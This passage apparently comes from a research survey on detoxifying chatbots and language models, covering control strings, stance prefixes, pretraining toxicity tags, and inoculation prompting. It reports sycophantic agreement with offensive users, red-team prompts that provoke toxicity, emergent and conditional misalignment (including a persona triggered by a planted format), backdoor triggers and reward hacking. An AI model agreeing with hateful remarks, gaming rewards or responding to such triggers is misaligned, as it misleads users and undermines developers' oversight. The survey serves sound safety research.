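The model fine-tuned only on inoffensive threads did at least as well as the one fine-tuned with labelled offensive examples, which weakens the usual objection to deleting bad examples. However, the first model's original training on Reddit had already included plenty of hostile text.

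The strings did not reduce variety, and plausibility rose by almost 19 points, presumably because of the additional training on Reddit threads. This rise complicates the comparison of agreement rates, because an incoherent reply rarely agrees with anything. If every agreeing reply were also plausible, the untagged model would have agreed in 33% of its plausible replies and the model with both strings in 26%. That assumption isn't quite true (the judges marked one of the published DialoGPT replies as implausible but agreeing), so this is only a hint that the strings had an effect that doesn't show in the headline figures.

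BlenderBot is the clearest example of a polite model that agrees with offensive users. It was the least offensive of the four models and agreed most. Baheti and colleagues found that its replies were mostly benign and empathetic, but often began with a phrase like "I know right?" When a commenter complained in crude terms about women on dating sites, BlenderBot agreed and said that the women just want to hook up. It had learned its tone from polite conversations between crowdworkers, in which agreeing with one's partner is nearly always harmless.

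Such agreement is not always offensive. In ToxiChat, crowdworkers marked as offensive 90.7% of the Reddit replies that agreed with an offensive comment. BlenderBot agreed with 65 comments in the human test but gave only 34 offensive replies, so the judges must have rated at least 31 of its agreements as not offensive. In one of these, BlenderBot answered an obscene rant about a basketball player by saying only that it didn't like him either and that he "flops a lot". An agreement rate counts this reply the same as support for a slur, so it overstates the harm.

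None of the models Baheti and colleagues tested had a tone string. Their results show that models can often agree with offensive users even with polite training or a "safe" string, and the same would probably be true with a "calm" or "cheerful" string.

### Letting the message decide the stance

Even when a fixed "neutral" string works, it also discourages agreement with all users, including inoffensive ones. Qian and Yan (2022), in *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control*, tried to make the control depend on the user's message, so that the chatbot would not support offensive remarks but would otherwise behave as usual.

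Qian and Yan replaced the control string with a prefix, a short block of trained numbers that the network processes as though it came before the text. Training adjusts only the prefix and leaves the model itself unchanged. The prefixes add about 960,000 parameters to DialoGPT, or 0.3% of its size.

The method uses prefixes at two levels. At the lower level, an ordinary toxicity prefix represents inoffensive replies. At the higher level, what Qian and Yan call a meta prefix goes before the user's message and makes the frozen model produce a stance prefix. The program adds the stance prefix to the toxicity prefix, number by number, and the sum guides the reply. Because the model computes the stance prefix from the message, offensive and harmless messages can lead to different stance prefixes without a separate classifier to tell them apart.

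Training needs a contrast, so there are two meta prefixes. One stands for acceptable replies, and the other for replies that support an offensive message. The loss has three parts:

L = 0.5 · L_LM + 0.3 · L_s + 0.4 · L_c

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the reply. The other two penalise stance prefixes that are too much alike:

L_s = max(0.8 − d_s, 0)² and L_c = max(0.8 − d_c, 0)²

For an offensive message, d_s is the distance between the stance prefixes that the two meta prefixes produce. The other distance, d_c, is between the average stance prefix for offensive messages and the average for inoffensive ones, both under the "acceptable" meta prefix. Each penalty is zero once its distance reaches 0.8. L_s trains the model to distinguish supporting an offensive message from not supporting it, and L_c trains it to treat offensive and inoffensive messages differently. After training, the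 developer discards the "unacceptable" prefixes.

Qian and Yan trained and tested on ToxiChat, with 300 test threads and ten replies to each. An automatic stance classifier gave each reply four scores that add up to 1, including one for support. Google's Perspective, which scores text for toxicity, rated each reply in isolation.

| Method | Support for offensive messages | Support for inoffensive messages | Toxicity of all replies | Perplexity |
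|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, no prefix | 0.253 | 0.262 | 0.156 | 110 |
| One prefix for safe replies | 0.323 | 0.369 | 0.158 | 162 |
| Separate classifier chooses the prefixes | 0.315 | 0.403 | 0.173 | 159 |
| Meta prefix | 0.225 | 0.262 | 0.157 | 157 |

The meta prefix cut support for offensive messages by 11% and did not change support for inoffensive ones. The simpler methods made the chatbot more supportive of all users, including offensive ones. Much of this increase came from the toxicity prefix, which on its own raised the support score to 0.403. Like the "safe" string, this prefix was meant to produce inoffensive replies but also encouraged agreement.

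Qian and Yan's data preparation may have contributed, because they dropped neutral replies from the training of every prefix and left only replies that took a side. With so few examples (1,000, after repeating some to balance the groups), training may have made the prefixes encourage opinionated replies as much as safe ones.

The gain is small and did not extend to offence. Toxicity was practically unchanged overall, and it rose a little in replies to offensive messages, from 0.188 to 0.199. Perplexity, which here measures how improbable the replies are under a larger language model, rose by 42%. Qian and Yan consider this a modest loss of quality, and it is in line with the other prefix methods, but no human read the replies to check. The new method replied to the message "i'll kill them again" by offering to teach the user how to deal with such a situation. This is less supportive than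 plain DialoGPT's "good one", but hardly sensible.

A low support score alone isn't enough, either. When Qian and Yan removed both contrast penalties, support for offensive messages fell further, to 0.200, but support for harmless messages also fell, and perplexity rose to 431.

### Agreement in newer assistants

No study published up to 2026 appears to have tested current assistants as ToxiChat did, by comparing how often they agree with offensive and inoffensive comments. Recent research measures a related behaviour called sycophancy, an excessive readiness to please the user. *ELEPHANT* (2025) tested eight models on Reddit posts about personal conflicts and found that they approved of the poster's behaviour in 42% of the cases where human readers had judged it inappropriate. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because it measures approval of behaviour, not agreement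 with offensive remarks.

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed 400 posts from a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions to seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model saw every post twice, once as an anonymous stranger's opinion and once as a message from the user. GPT-4.1 labelled the stance of every response, and its labels matched those of human annotators well on a sample. Li and colleagues deliberately treated stance as separate from politeness and empathy.

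A model that had disagreed with a stranger's opinion almost never fully agreed with it when it came from the user. It more often found some merit in the opinion, as Llama 3.3 did in 46.8% of such cases and Claude in 17.6%, or avoided taking a position, as GPT-5 did in 17.6%. The models also seldom agreed completely with the stranger's opinion, with rates from 0.3% for Claude to 16.0% for GPT-4o. These results look better than replies such as "I know right?", but the posts ranged from harmless preferences to misinformation and sweeping generalisations, and nobody labelled which of them were offensive.

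Empathy was again a poor guide to a response's stance. Responses that took no position had the highest empathy scores, those that disagreed were also fairly empathetic, and those that agreed had the lowest scores. When the instructions to GPT-4o mentioned that the user had been feeling angry, the share of its disagreements that changed to no position rose by 63 percentage points.

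## Toxicity tags in language model pretraining

The same method works on the general language models that developers turn into chatbots. During pretraining, these models learn to continue text from web pages, books and other sources, and developers can add control strings to that text. These strings are usually called tags, and most of them mark toxicity, meaning language rude or hateful enough to drive people out of a discussion. In 2020, researchers added a tag to a finished model, but it had little effect. In two 2023 studies, tags used throughout pretraining reduced toxic output by 60% to 90%. Researchers still disagree about whether it is better to tag toxic text or delete it.

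### A tag added to a finished model

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) split about 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and had language models continue the first halves. They deliberately chose many toxic sentences, so about 22% of the prompts are toxic. Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, scores each continuation from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic.

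Each model generates 25 continuations per prompt. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 is toxic, so it is much higher than a flag rate, which is the share of individual continuations flagged as toxic. If each continuation independently had a 3% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be 53%.

Gehman and colleagues tried several ways of making GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, less toxic. To test tags, they trained it further on about 150,000 randomly chosen web documents, each starting with a token that marked it as toxic or nontoxic. They then put the nontoxic token before every prompt. For comparison, they trained another copy without tags on about 150,000 documents from the least toxic 2% of the same collection. They also tried a blocklist. The first three columns give the toxicity probability.

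| Method | No prompt | Toxic prompt | Nontoxic prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 33% | 88% | 48% | 18.04 |
| Nontoxic tag | 26% | 84% | 44% | 18.91 |
| Blocklist | 27% | 81% | 43% | |
| Further training on nontoxic text | 9% | 59% | 23% | 18.57 |

The tag did no better than the blocklist and much worse than training on nontoxic text. The measure probably explains why that training seems to help less after a toxic prompt. If all continuations of a given kind of prompt are equally likely to be toxic, the figures correspond to a drop of nearly 60% in that likelihood for both toxic and nontoxic prompts.

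The comparison put the nontoxic tag at a disadvantage because the tag covered so much text. If Gehman and colleagues drew the line at 0.5, as they did for prompts, about 98% of the random documents were nontoxic. A model that followed the tag perfectly would still imitate nearly all web text, while the other copy imitated only the cleanest 2%. Tagging whole documents is also imprecise, since a long, mostly civil article can contain a vicious sentence. The tags were also introduced only after GPT-2 had finished pretraining.

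Perspective's toxicity scores are sometimes wrong. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 of GPT-2's texts and agreed with Perspective on 80% of them. They also cite evidence that such classifiers overrate the toxicity of African American English and of harmless sentences that mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man".

### Tags in plain English

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA used tags from the start of pretraining in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023). They cut the text into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. They put a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before a random 90% of the samples that scored below 0.1, and added a sentence calling the sample toxic to a random 90% of those that scored 0.5 or more. They left the rest untagged. As a result, 31% of all samples had a non-toxic tag and 4% had a toxic one.

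The models had 357 million, 1.3 billion or 8.3 billion parameters. The longest training runs used 150 million samples, or about 300 billion tokens. Prabhumoye and colleagues also trained filtered models, replacing every sample that scored 0.5 or more for toxicity with a less toxic one so that all models trained on the same amount of text. The table gives the toxicity probability on the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

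| Parameters | Ordinary training | Filtered | Tagged, no tag at use | Tagged, non-toxic tag at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 35% | 30% | 33% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 37% | 31% | 34% | 14% |
| 8.3 billion | 35% | 28% | 30% | 11% |

The toxicity probability was 60% to 70% lower with the tag than with ordinary training. In one published example, the prompt is about a woman's claims regarding all African-Americans. The ordinary model continues that they are lazy, while the tagged model continues that those in Philadelphia have had equal treatment in voting.

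General ability hardly changed. Average accuracy on five standard benchmarks, run without the tag, rose by about half a point for the smallest and largest models and fell by 0.7 points for the middle one. On a writing task that included the tag, the 357-million-parameter model scored slightly below its ordinary counterpart and the 1.3-billion-parameter model slightly above.

Here the tag was more selective than the filter, the reverse of the GPT-2 experiment. The non-toxic tag marked the cleanest third of the text, while the filter kept 96% of it. Stricter filters reduced toxicity further, but not as much as the tag. In a smaller experiment with the 357-million-parameter model, the toxicity probability was 36% with ordinary training, 29% with the standard filter, 25% with a filter threshold of 0.4, 23% with a threshold of 0.35, and 15% with the tag.

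Prabhumoye and colleagues did not filter more strictly because they would have had trouble finding enough clean text to replace what they removed. Tags avoid this problem because a developer can define "non-toxic" as narrowly as they like and still train on all the data.

However, the model needs enough examples of the tag. When only 11% of the eligible clean samples had it, the toxicity probability in the longer runs was 25% for the 357-million-parameter model and 18% for the 1.3-billion-parameter one, compared with 14% for both with the full share. The tag's wording can also matter. Tags that gave Perspective's exact score, to two decimal places, lowered the toxicity probability by 7%, much less than tags with just two fixed values. Perhaps the exact scores split the data into too many small groups for the model to learn what each score meant.

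### Good and bad sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tagged individual sentences, which they found much more effective than tagging whole documents. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, about 1% of the text in NVIDIA's longest runs. They scored every sentence with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, and put a "good" or "bad" tag before most sentences based on the scores. They left 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

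The paper lists a threshold of 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, which apparently means that a sentence counted as "bad" if Detoxify gave it more than a 0.056% chance of being toxic. This threshold is so strict that many harmless sentences probably counted as "bad" too.

To generate text, the operator puts the "good" tag at the start and prevents the model from writing either tag itself. Across 4,096 texts generated without a prompt, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, 92% lower than the 0.0141 for a model with ordinary training.

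The comparison with filtering is fairer here than in the other two studies, because the filter was nearly as strict as the tag. Korbak and colleagues discarded documents whose average toxicity exceeded 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ and repeated the remaining text until the model had trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering ranked second to tagging at reducing toxicity. The researchers also used similarity to GPT-3's predictions as a rough measure of general ability, and the tagged model's predictions were closer to GPT-3's than the filtered model's were.

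The models scored similarly on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests for which the researchers fine-tuned each model. The ordinary model averaged 72.1, the tagged model 71.4 and the filtered model 71.0, with standard deviations of about half a point or more. The tagged model's texts were somewhat less varied than the ordinary model's.

All three studies used one classifier both to assign the labels and to score the results. As in the BlenderBot experiments, this may make the tags look more effective than they are.

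### Prompts written to provoke the model

Korbak and colleagues also tested the model on adversarial prompts written by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. They asked InstructGPT for incomplete sentences that a language model would probably finish offensively, and scored the target model's continuations. They then showed InstructGPT some of the most successful prompts and asked for more, repeating the process for ten rounds.

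Even after ten rounds, the tagged model's average toxicity was up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. The most effective prompts, mostly crude insults, produced an average toxicity of 0.96 in the ordinary model and 0.16 in the tagged one. But the scores kept rising from round to round without levelling off, so a more persistent attacker would probably have raised them further.

In Facebook AI's adversarial test, by contrast, the "calm" string brought no measurable gain. One likely reason for the difference is that the "good" tag refers to toxicity itself rather than tone. The tests also differ in that Korbak and colleagues used a classifier rather than human judges to assess the output, and the classifier would probably pass a polite endorsement of something hateful.

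Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of each token in a toxic sentence instead of tagging the sentence, resisted attack even better. The most effective prompts against it produced an average toxicity of only 0.008. However, the resulting model averaged 68.8 on GLUE and was very inaccurate at predicting the last word of a passage.

### Why late tags are weaker

Korbak and colleagues tested whether tags have to be there from the start by taking models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training without tags and using tags for the rest. Both produced more toxic output than the model trained with tags throughout. The researchers ran the same comparison for personal information, such as email addresses, where lower scores mean that the model reveals less. The scores were 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags in the second half and 0.0023 with tags in the last tenth.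 The model with tags throughout took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a late-tagged model reached after one.

This helps explain why the "Safe" string of 2020 did less for BlenderBot, which learned it in fine-tuning, than for a smaller model that had it from the start. Korbak and colleagues kept the model and the text the same in their comparison, which the 2020 comparison did not, so their result makes it more likely that BlenderBot's late start was part of the problem.

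Even the last tenth of training was a large share by normal standards, since the fine-tuning runs they cite used between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training budget. They also found that adding two new tokens to a trained model's vocabulary made the model noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens of further training, so a short fine-tuning run might end before the model recovers.

Starting the tags late also means fewer tagged sentences, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. It also doesn't rule out the other explanation for BlenderBot, that its polite fine-tuning data had too few offensive examples. Not all of the data may need tags, since Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 had good results on toxicity with only a fraction tagged.

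### A tag that works as a warning

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) use a tag that the operator never sets. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text in which a special token marks potentially unsafe passages. They inserted the token at random positions in each such passage, amounting to 5% of its length, and never in safe text. The model learns to predict this token like any other, so the probability it assigns to the token at any point is a rough estimate of how unsafe the text has become.

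Safe Beam Search uses this estimate while the model generates text. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial texts and repeatedly extends the most probable ones. The safe version adds a check at each token.

1. Extend every unfinished version with several possible next tokens.
2. For each result, compute the probability that the warning token would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest probabilities.
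4. From the rest, keep the versions that the model considers most likely as text.

Like DIRECTOR, Safe Beam Search acts directly on the model's own estimate of how safe the text is.

Maini and colleagues measured safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with. These included requests for help with fraud or hacking as well as for offensive text, so the figures aren't comparable with toxicity scores. After pretraining, every model had ordinary safety training, which brought the rate close to zero. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless maths problems and measured the rate again. In some models, the fine-tuning undid much of the safety training.

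| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| With the warning tag as well | about 8% |

The rewritten text keeps the facts of an unsafe passage but explains the danger or the history. The moral education data consists of articles on why certain behaviour is harmful.

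Maini and colleagues also added the tag only during fine-tuning, and the attack success rate was about 30%, compared with about 8% for tags in pretraining. They conclude that late tags are brittle. The gap probably overstates the effect of timing, because the late-tagged model had trained on ordinary web text, whereas the 8% model seems to have also had the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. Early tags still had a much larger effect when each model is compared with the matching one without tags. They lowered the rate from 20.0% to about 8%, or by 60%, while late tags lowered it from 38.8% to about 30%, or by roughly a quarter.

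The model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one trained on unfiltered text. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests, but a test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics found no increase.

### When to introduce the tags

In a follow-up study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. They began with safe text only and introduced the tags, rewritten text and refusals at the start, after 20% of training, after 60% or never.

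The best time to start adding tags during training depended on how the model generated replies. With Safe Beam Search, the safest model had tags from the start, which fits the earlier finding that tags added later are weaker. With ordinary sampling, which doesn't use the tags, models that first trained on safe text were safer. The base model that trained on safe text throughout was the least safe.

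This supports the finding that pretraining on safe text alone makes a model easier to misuse. All five researchers also worked on *Safety Pretraining* and used the same data and methods, so this isn't an independent replication.

### How toxic text can help

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) offers a possible explanation. It compares models trained with different amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text were better at classifying text as toxic. They also wrote more toxic text at first, but detoxification methods applied after pretraining worked better on them.

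A model that has seen few toxic examples may represent toxicity in its activations in a way that overlaps with other properties, such as anger or slang. Steering it away from toxicity then also changes those properties, and the quality of the text may drop before the toxicity is gone. In the study, the representation became less entangled when the model saw more toxic examples, so steering can change toxicity with less effect on other properties.

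Including toxic text helps only up to a point, because too much can make the model harder to steer again. The study leaves open how to calculate the best amount. It also doesn't show that tags are necessary, because its results concern the inclusion of toxic text, which a developer could keep without labelling it.

### The case for filtering and the case for tagging

A filtered model doesn't depend on anyone setting a tag. In NVIDIA's experiments, the filtered models were less toxic than the tagged ones at every model size when the tag was absent. This matters little to a company that runs its own chatbot and can attach the tag to every conversation, but it matters more to a developer who publishes a model for download, because users can leave the tag off or choose the toxic one. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their toxic tag would produce toxic text.

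Some comparisons also understate how well filtering can work. Further training on the cleanest 2% of web text worked well for GPT-2, and NVIDIA's filter improved each time the researchers made it stricter. Only Korbak and colleagues compared a strict tag with a similarly strict filter, and they used a very small model.

The main drawback of a strict filter is that it discards text. In the experiments by Sam and colleagues, the model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with rewritten and tagged material from the start. The average difference across seven benchmarks was only about one point (36.1% against 37.2%). This loss would matter more to a developer short of good text.

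It is less clear that filtering leaves a model unable to recognise offensive language. NVIDIA tested its 8.3-billion-parameter models on identifying offensive posts and insults, where guessing scores 50. The ordinary model scored 54.7, the filtered one 61.0 and the tagged one 61.7. The filter therefore helped about as much as the tags did, possibly because it removed only the most toxic 4% of samples and left plenty of milder examples. When Prabhumoye and colleagues removed whole documents without replacing them, the score fell by 8%, but they used a 357-million-parameter model, and models of that size scored little better than guessing.

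The evidence that filtering makes a model comply with more harmful requests is more worrying, but also limited. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is modest, and the group that reported it also proposed the alternative to filtering. Much of the later improvement came from refusals and moral education, which could be added just as well to a filtered dataset. Maini and colleagues added them only after the rewritten text, so their results don't show how well safe text and refusals would work together.

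Neither filtering nor tagging avoids the classifier's biases. If a classifier wrongly marks text in African American English as toxic, a filter removes that text from the training data. Prabhumoye and colleagues present tagging as a way to avoid this because it keeps all the text. But a model trained on the same mistaken labels will tend to avoid the dialect whenever the operator asks for non-toxic text, so tagging may only move the bias from the training data to the output.

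Filtering is still used. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering harmful content from the model's pretraining data and then applying safety training. The developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information, and they plan to add filters for specific kinds of harm.

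## Training with a negative instruction and removing it at use

Inoculation prompting, which two research groups introduced in October 2025, is an alternative to deleting offensive training examples or marking them with tags. The developer adds an instruction that requests the bad behaviour, such as "be mean", to every training example and leaves it out when people use the model. The model then misbehaves less than it would after ordinary training on the same examples. In one of the first studies, this made a model's replies to Reddit debates less harassing. In a 2026 test on larger models, harassment fell modestly in two models and more than doubled in a third.

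### How it differs from a positive control string

| Step | Positive control string | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | A person or classifier labels each reply, for instance "calm" or "hostile" | The developer writes one sentence that asks for the unwanted behaviour |
| Training input | Each example carries its own label | Every example carries the same request |
| What the model learns | Which replies go with which label | That the unwanted behaviour goes with the request |
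| Use | The operator sets the good value | The operator leaves the request out |

The good and bad tags in pretraining follow the middle column, and the "negative" string of 2020 did too. Operators replaced that string with "positive/neutral" instead of leaving it out.

Inoculation needs no labels, so a developer can use it even when nearly every example is bad. A positive string is of little use with such data because the model has few good replies to associate with it. But when an operator chooses "calm", the model receives a string it was fine-tuned with, whereas an inoculated model is used without the negative instruction and so receives an input unlike any in its fine-tuning. Inoculation therefore works only if useful skills carry over to this new situation and the bad behaviour doesn't.

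### Separating two habits

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model could learn one habit from examples that always showed two. They rewrote answers to school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B on them. They trained one version with the system prompt (the operator's standing instruction) "You always respond in Spanish." Under a new system prompt that asked for concise replies, this version answered in English capitals 75% of the time, compared with 2% after training without that instruction, even though the training data contained no English replies. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, 96% of replies were in Spanish without capitals, compared with 0% after training without the instruction.

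The result depended on the prompt at use. Without the words "Be concise", the share of replies in English capitals was 35%.

Tan and colleagues also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd but harmless tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the broader misbehaviour in all three. But the models still wrote insecure code, perhaps because the instruction described malice rather than bad code.

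### Toxic replies to Reddit debates

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, ran the experiment closest to the tone strings of 2020. They wanted a model to learn to persuade without learning to insult. They took replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on about 24,000 that were both persuasive and toxic.

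OpenAI's moderation tool scored each reply for harassment from 0 to 1, and Claude Sonnet scored its persuasiveness from 0 to 10. The training replies averaged 0.362 for harassment and 5.82 for persuasiveness.

Wichers and colleagues tried five requests, each placed before the Reddit post during training. Two asked for a mean and disrespectful response, one more strongly worded than the other, and a third also asked for profanity. The fourth asked for a harassing response, and the fifth for one that would "trigger a moderation API".

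Training with a negative instruction and removing it at use led to less harassment than ordinary training followed by a safety instruction at use. This held for four of the five negative instructions tested, all except the one asking the model to trigger a moderation tool. The wording "very mean and disrespectful" worked better than "harassing". Irrelevant instructions, such as one to answer in English, reduced harassment less, so the effect doesn't come just from changing the prompt between training and use. The four successful instructions also made replies slightly more persuasive, although the judge may find polite arguments more convincing.

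The comparison with a safety instruction suggests that asking a model to be nice doesn't fully undo what it learned from toxic examples. Wichers and colleagues show the harassment scores only in a chart. They also report that the method may work less well in this setting with longer training, possibly because the model stops treating the request as an ordinary instruction.

### Praise and agreement

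Another experiment by Wichers and colleagues separates tone from agreement. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B on maths conversations in which the user proposed an answer and the assistant praised it. The user's answers in the training data were always correct, so the model learned to confirm even wrong answers.

Training with instructions that asked for praise reduced the praise in later replies, but most of these instructions did not reduce agreement with wrong answers. To reduce agreement, an instruction usually had to describe that behaviour, as in "Behave as if the above solution is correct." Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made that instruction much less effective. Training with an instruction to be rude may therefore not reduce other offensive behaviour, such as polite agreement with a slur.

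### Why asking for the behaviour helps

Training changes a model only as far as its predictions differ from the examples. If a model told to be mean already writes mean replies, mean examples have little left to teach it. Wichers and colleagues describe this as removing the pressure to internalise the behaviour. They express the idea in a rough equation:

change in default behaviour = k × (level in the training replies − level the model already shows when asked)

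The factor k is the share of the change that carries over when the request is absent. Suppose a model's harassment score is 0.02 normally and 0.30 when told to be mean, and the training replies average 0.36. With the request, training has to add only 0.06. If k is 1, the default score rises to 0.08, whereas ordinary training would raise it to 0.36. (The first two scores are invented.)

The equation predicts that the request that draws out the most bad behaviour before training will work best. In the Reddit experiment, the correlation between how much bad behaviour a request drew out and how well it worked was 0.69, and in three other experiments it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The rule fails when a model doesn't follow the request. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that requests for harmful advice often drew out little of it, possibly because the models refused. The same problem could arise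 with chatbots that already have safety training and decline to be cruel.

The equation also shows that if the request draws out a wanted trait as well, training teaches less of that trait. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on replies that were both playful and brief, with a request for brevity, and the model learned to be playful without becoming brief. When the replies were empathetic and playful and the request was for playfulness, the model learned neither trait, because playful replies tend to be empathetic too and the request drew out both. The same overlap could make it hard to remove rudeness while keeping, for instance, frankness.

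### Harassment in larger models

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, repeated the Reddit experiment with three larger models and 5,000 training examples. In their variant, a quarter of the training consists of clean examples without the request. A language model scored harassment from 0 to 1, and the scores here are multiplied by 100. "Told to be mean" covers the training request and four close variants.

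| Model | Not asked, ordinary training | Not asked, inoculated | Told to be mean, before training | Told to be mean, ordinary training | Told to be mean, inoculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.7 | 18.2 | 59 | 60.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.8 | 19.5 | 13 | 59.2 | 24.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 8.8 | 20.3 | 65 | 81.8 | 26.4 |

The last column fits the proposed mechanism well. Before training, the models scored between 13 and 65 when told to be mean. After inoculation, all three scored about 25, presumably close to the level of the training replies. Qwen and OLMo had been nastier than those replies when told to be mean, so training with the instruction made them milder. Wichers and colleagues also found that their inoculated model produced less harassment than the ordinary one when told to be mean.

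The scores without a request fit the equation much less well. Qwen and OLMo already exceeded 25 when told to be mean, so the equation predicts no rise in their default harassment. Yet they scored 18.2 and 20.3 by default, which seems high for assistants not asked to be rude.

The test may be part of the reason, because it averages over six kinds of system prompt. One kind tells the model not to do what the training request asked, and another shares a keyword with that request. Such prompts could bring the behaviour back in an inoculated model while having little effect on the other models. The test also can't show whether the models kept the wanted skill, because persuasiveness collapsed under every method, including ordinary training.

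A method called GRAFT worked better than plain inoculation. It directs the changes from flagged examples into separate parameters, which the developer deletes before use. This reduced harassment to 3.8 for Qwen and 4.5 for OLMo, but the Gemma run failed. Unlike plain inoculation, GRAFT requires the developer to know which examples are bad.

Facebook AI's adversarial test included people who insult or provoke the chatbot, but neither Reddit experiment did. How inoculation affects replies to such people is therefore unknown.

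### When the behaviour comes back

An inoculated model can still misbehave, and an instruction similar to the one used in training can bring the behaviour back. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. When they asked the model to give its name in the format of those 90 answers, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

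They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When the instruction was removed at use, seven of the ten gave that name in at most 1% of replies. When it was kept, the nine models in which inoculation had worked gave the name almost every time. The name also appeared often under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the name and others gave it in 90% of replies.

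Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a "malicious, evil" instruction. A system prompt that encouraged blunt, politically incorrect replies then produced especially high rates of misaligned answers. The prompt had no such effect on the original model, so an operator who tested it there would have seen no problem.

The training instruction affects how easily prompts can bring back the unwanted behavior. When Dubiński and colleagues used an instruction about a well-known 20th-century person, the Hitler persona returned only under very similar prompts. Africa and Holmes replaced the English request with a new token and deleted it before the model was used, so that no user could type it. On a task about extreme sports, Qwen responded to the English request with misaligned answers 32% of the time after inoculation with English and 0.1% of the time after inoculation with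 the token.

The token didn't help with harassment. When told to be mean, the token-trained models scored between 40.6 and 54.2, well above the score of about 25 for models inoculated in English. A developer can hide a special token, but a chatbot that understands English can still follow an instruction to be mean. A learned token doesn't always prevent accidental triggers either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), synonyms for the token and instructions that negated it often still produced the bad behaviour.

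### Wanted skills and advance knowledge

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, argue that the standard method suppresses wanted skills because it never shows the model using them without the request. They propose the same variant that Africa and Holmes used. A small set of clean examples, 5% of the data, is paired with varied ordinary prompts and makes up a quarter of the training, while the remaining examples keep the request. Across six pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, models trained this way kept more of the wanted trait on average, and showed less of the unwanted one, than models trained with standard inoculation.

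This brings back some of the labelling that inoculation was supposed to avoid, and bad replies must not be labelled as clean. The unwanted trait increased substantially when Dymkiewicz and colleagues put bad replies among the clean ones, but putting clean replies among the bad ones had little effect. Tone strings are also vulnerable to bad replies being labelled as clean.

Some of the apparent benefit may also come from the model learning less in general. A model trained with any fixed phrase may link everything it learns, good and bad, to that phrase. According to Africa and Holmes, Riché and Warncke attribute part of the method's effect to this in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*. It can't be the whole explanation, because irrelevant instructions worked much less well in experiments by Wichers and colleagues.

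The developer must also know which behaviour to ask for. This is easy for insults and harder for behaviour that nobody has noticed in the data. A general description can be enough, as the "malicious, evil" instruction was for three different datasets. Tan and colleagues also used an instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" to block a trigger phrase planted in the training data. They still had to know that the data might contain a trigger.

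### Use by developers

Anthropic has used the method in production. Africa and Holmes cite its risk reports, which describe inoculation in high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. The aim was to stop bad behaviour learned in training from spreading, not to make replies more polite. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The main worry is reward hacking, in which the model games the test that scores those attempts.

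Training a model on its own replies may make the bad behaviour less likely to return. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a request for such answers in the training input. When another model had written the examples, repeating the request at use produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 22% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was about 12%, and prompts that only resembled the request no longer had an effect.

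## Tone settings in AI assistants

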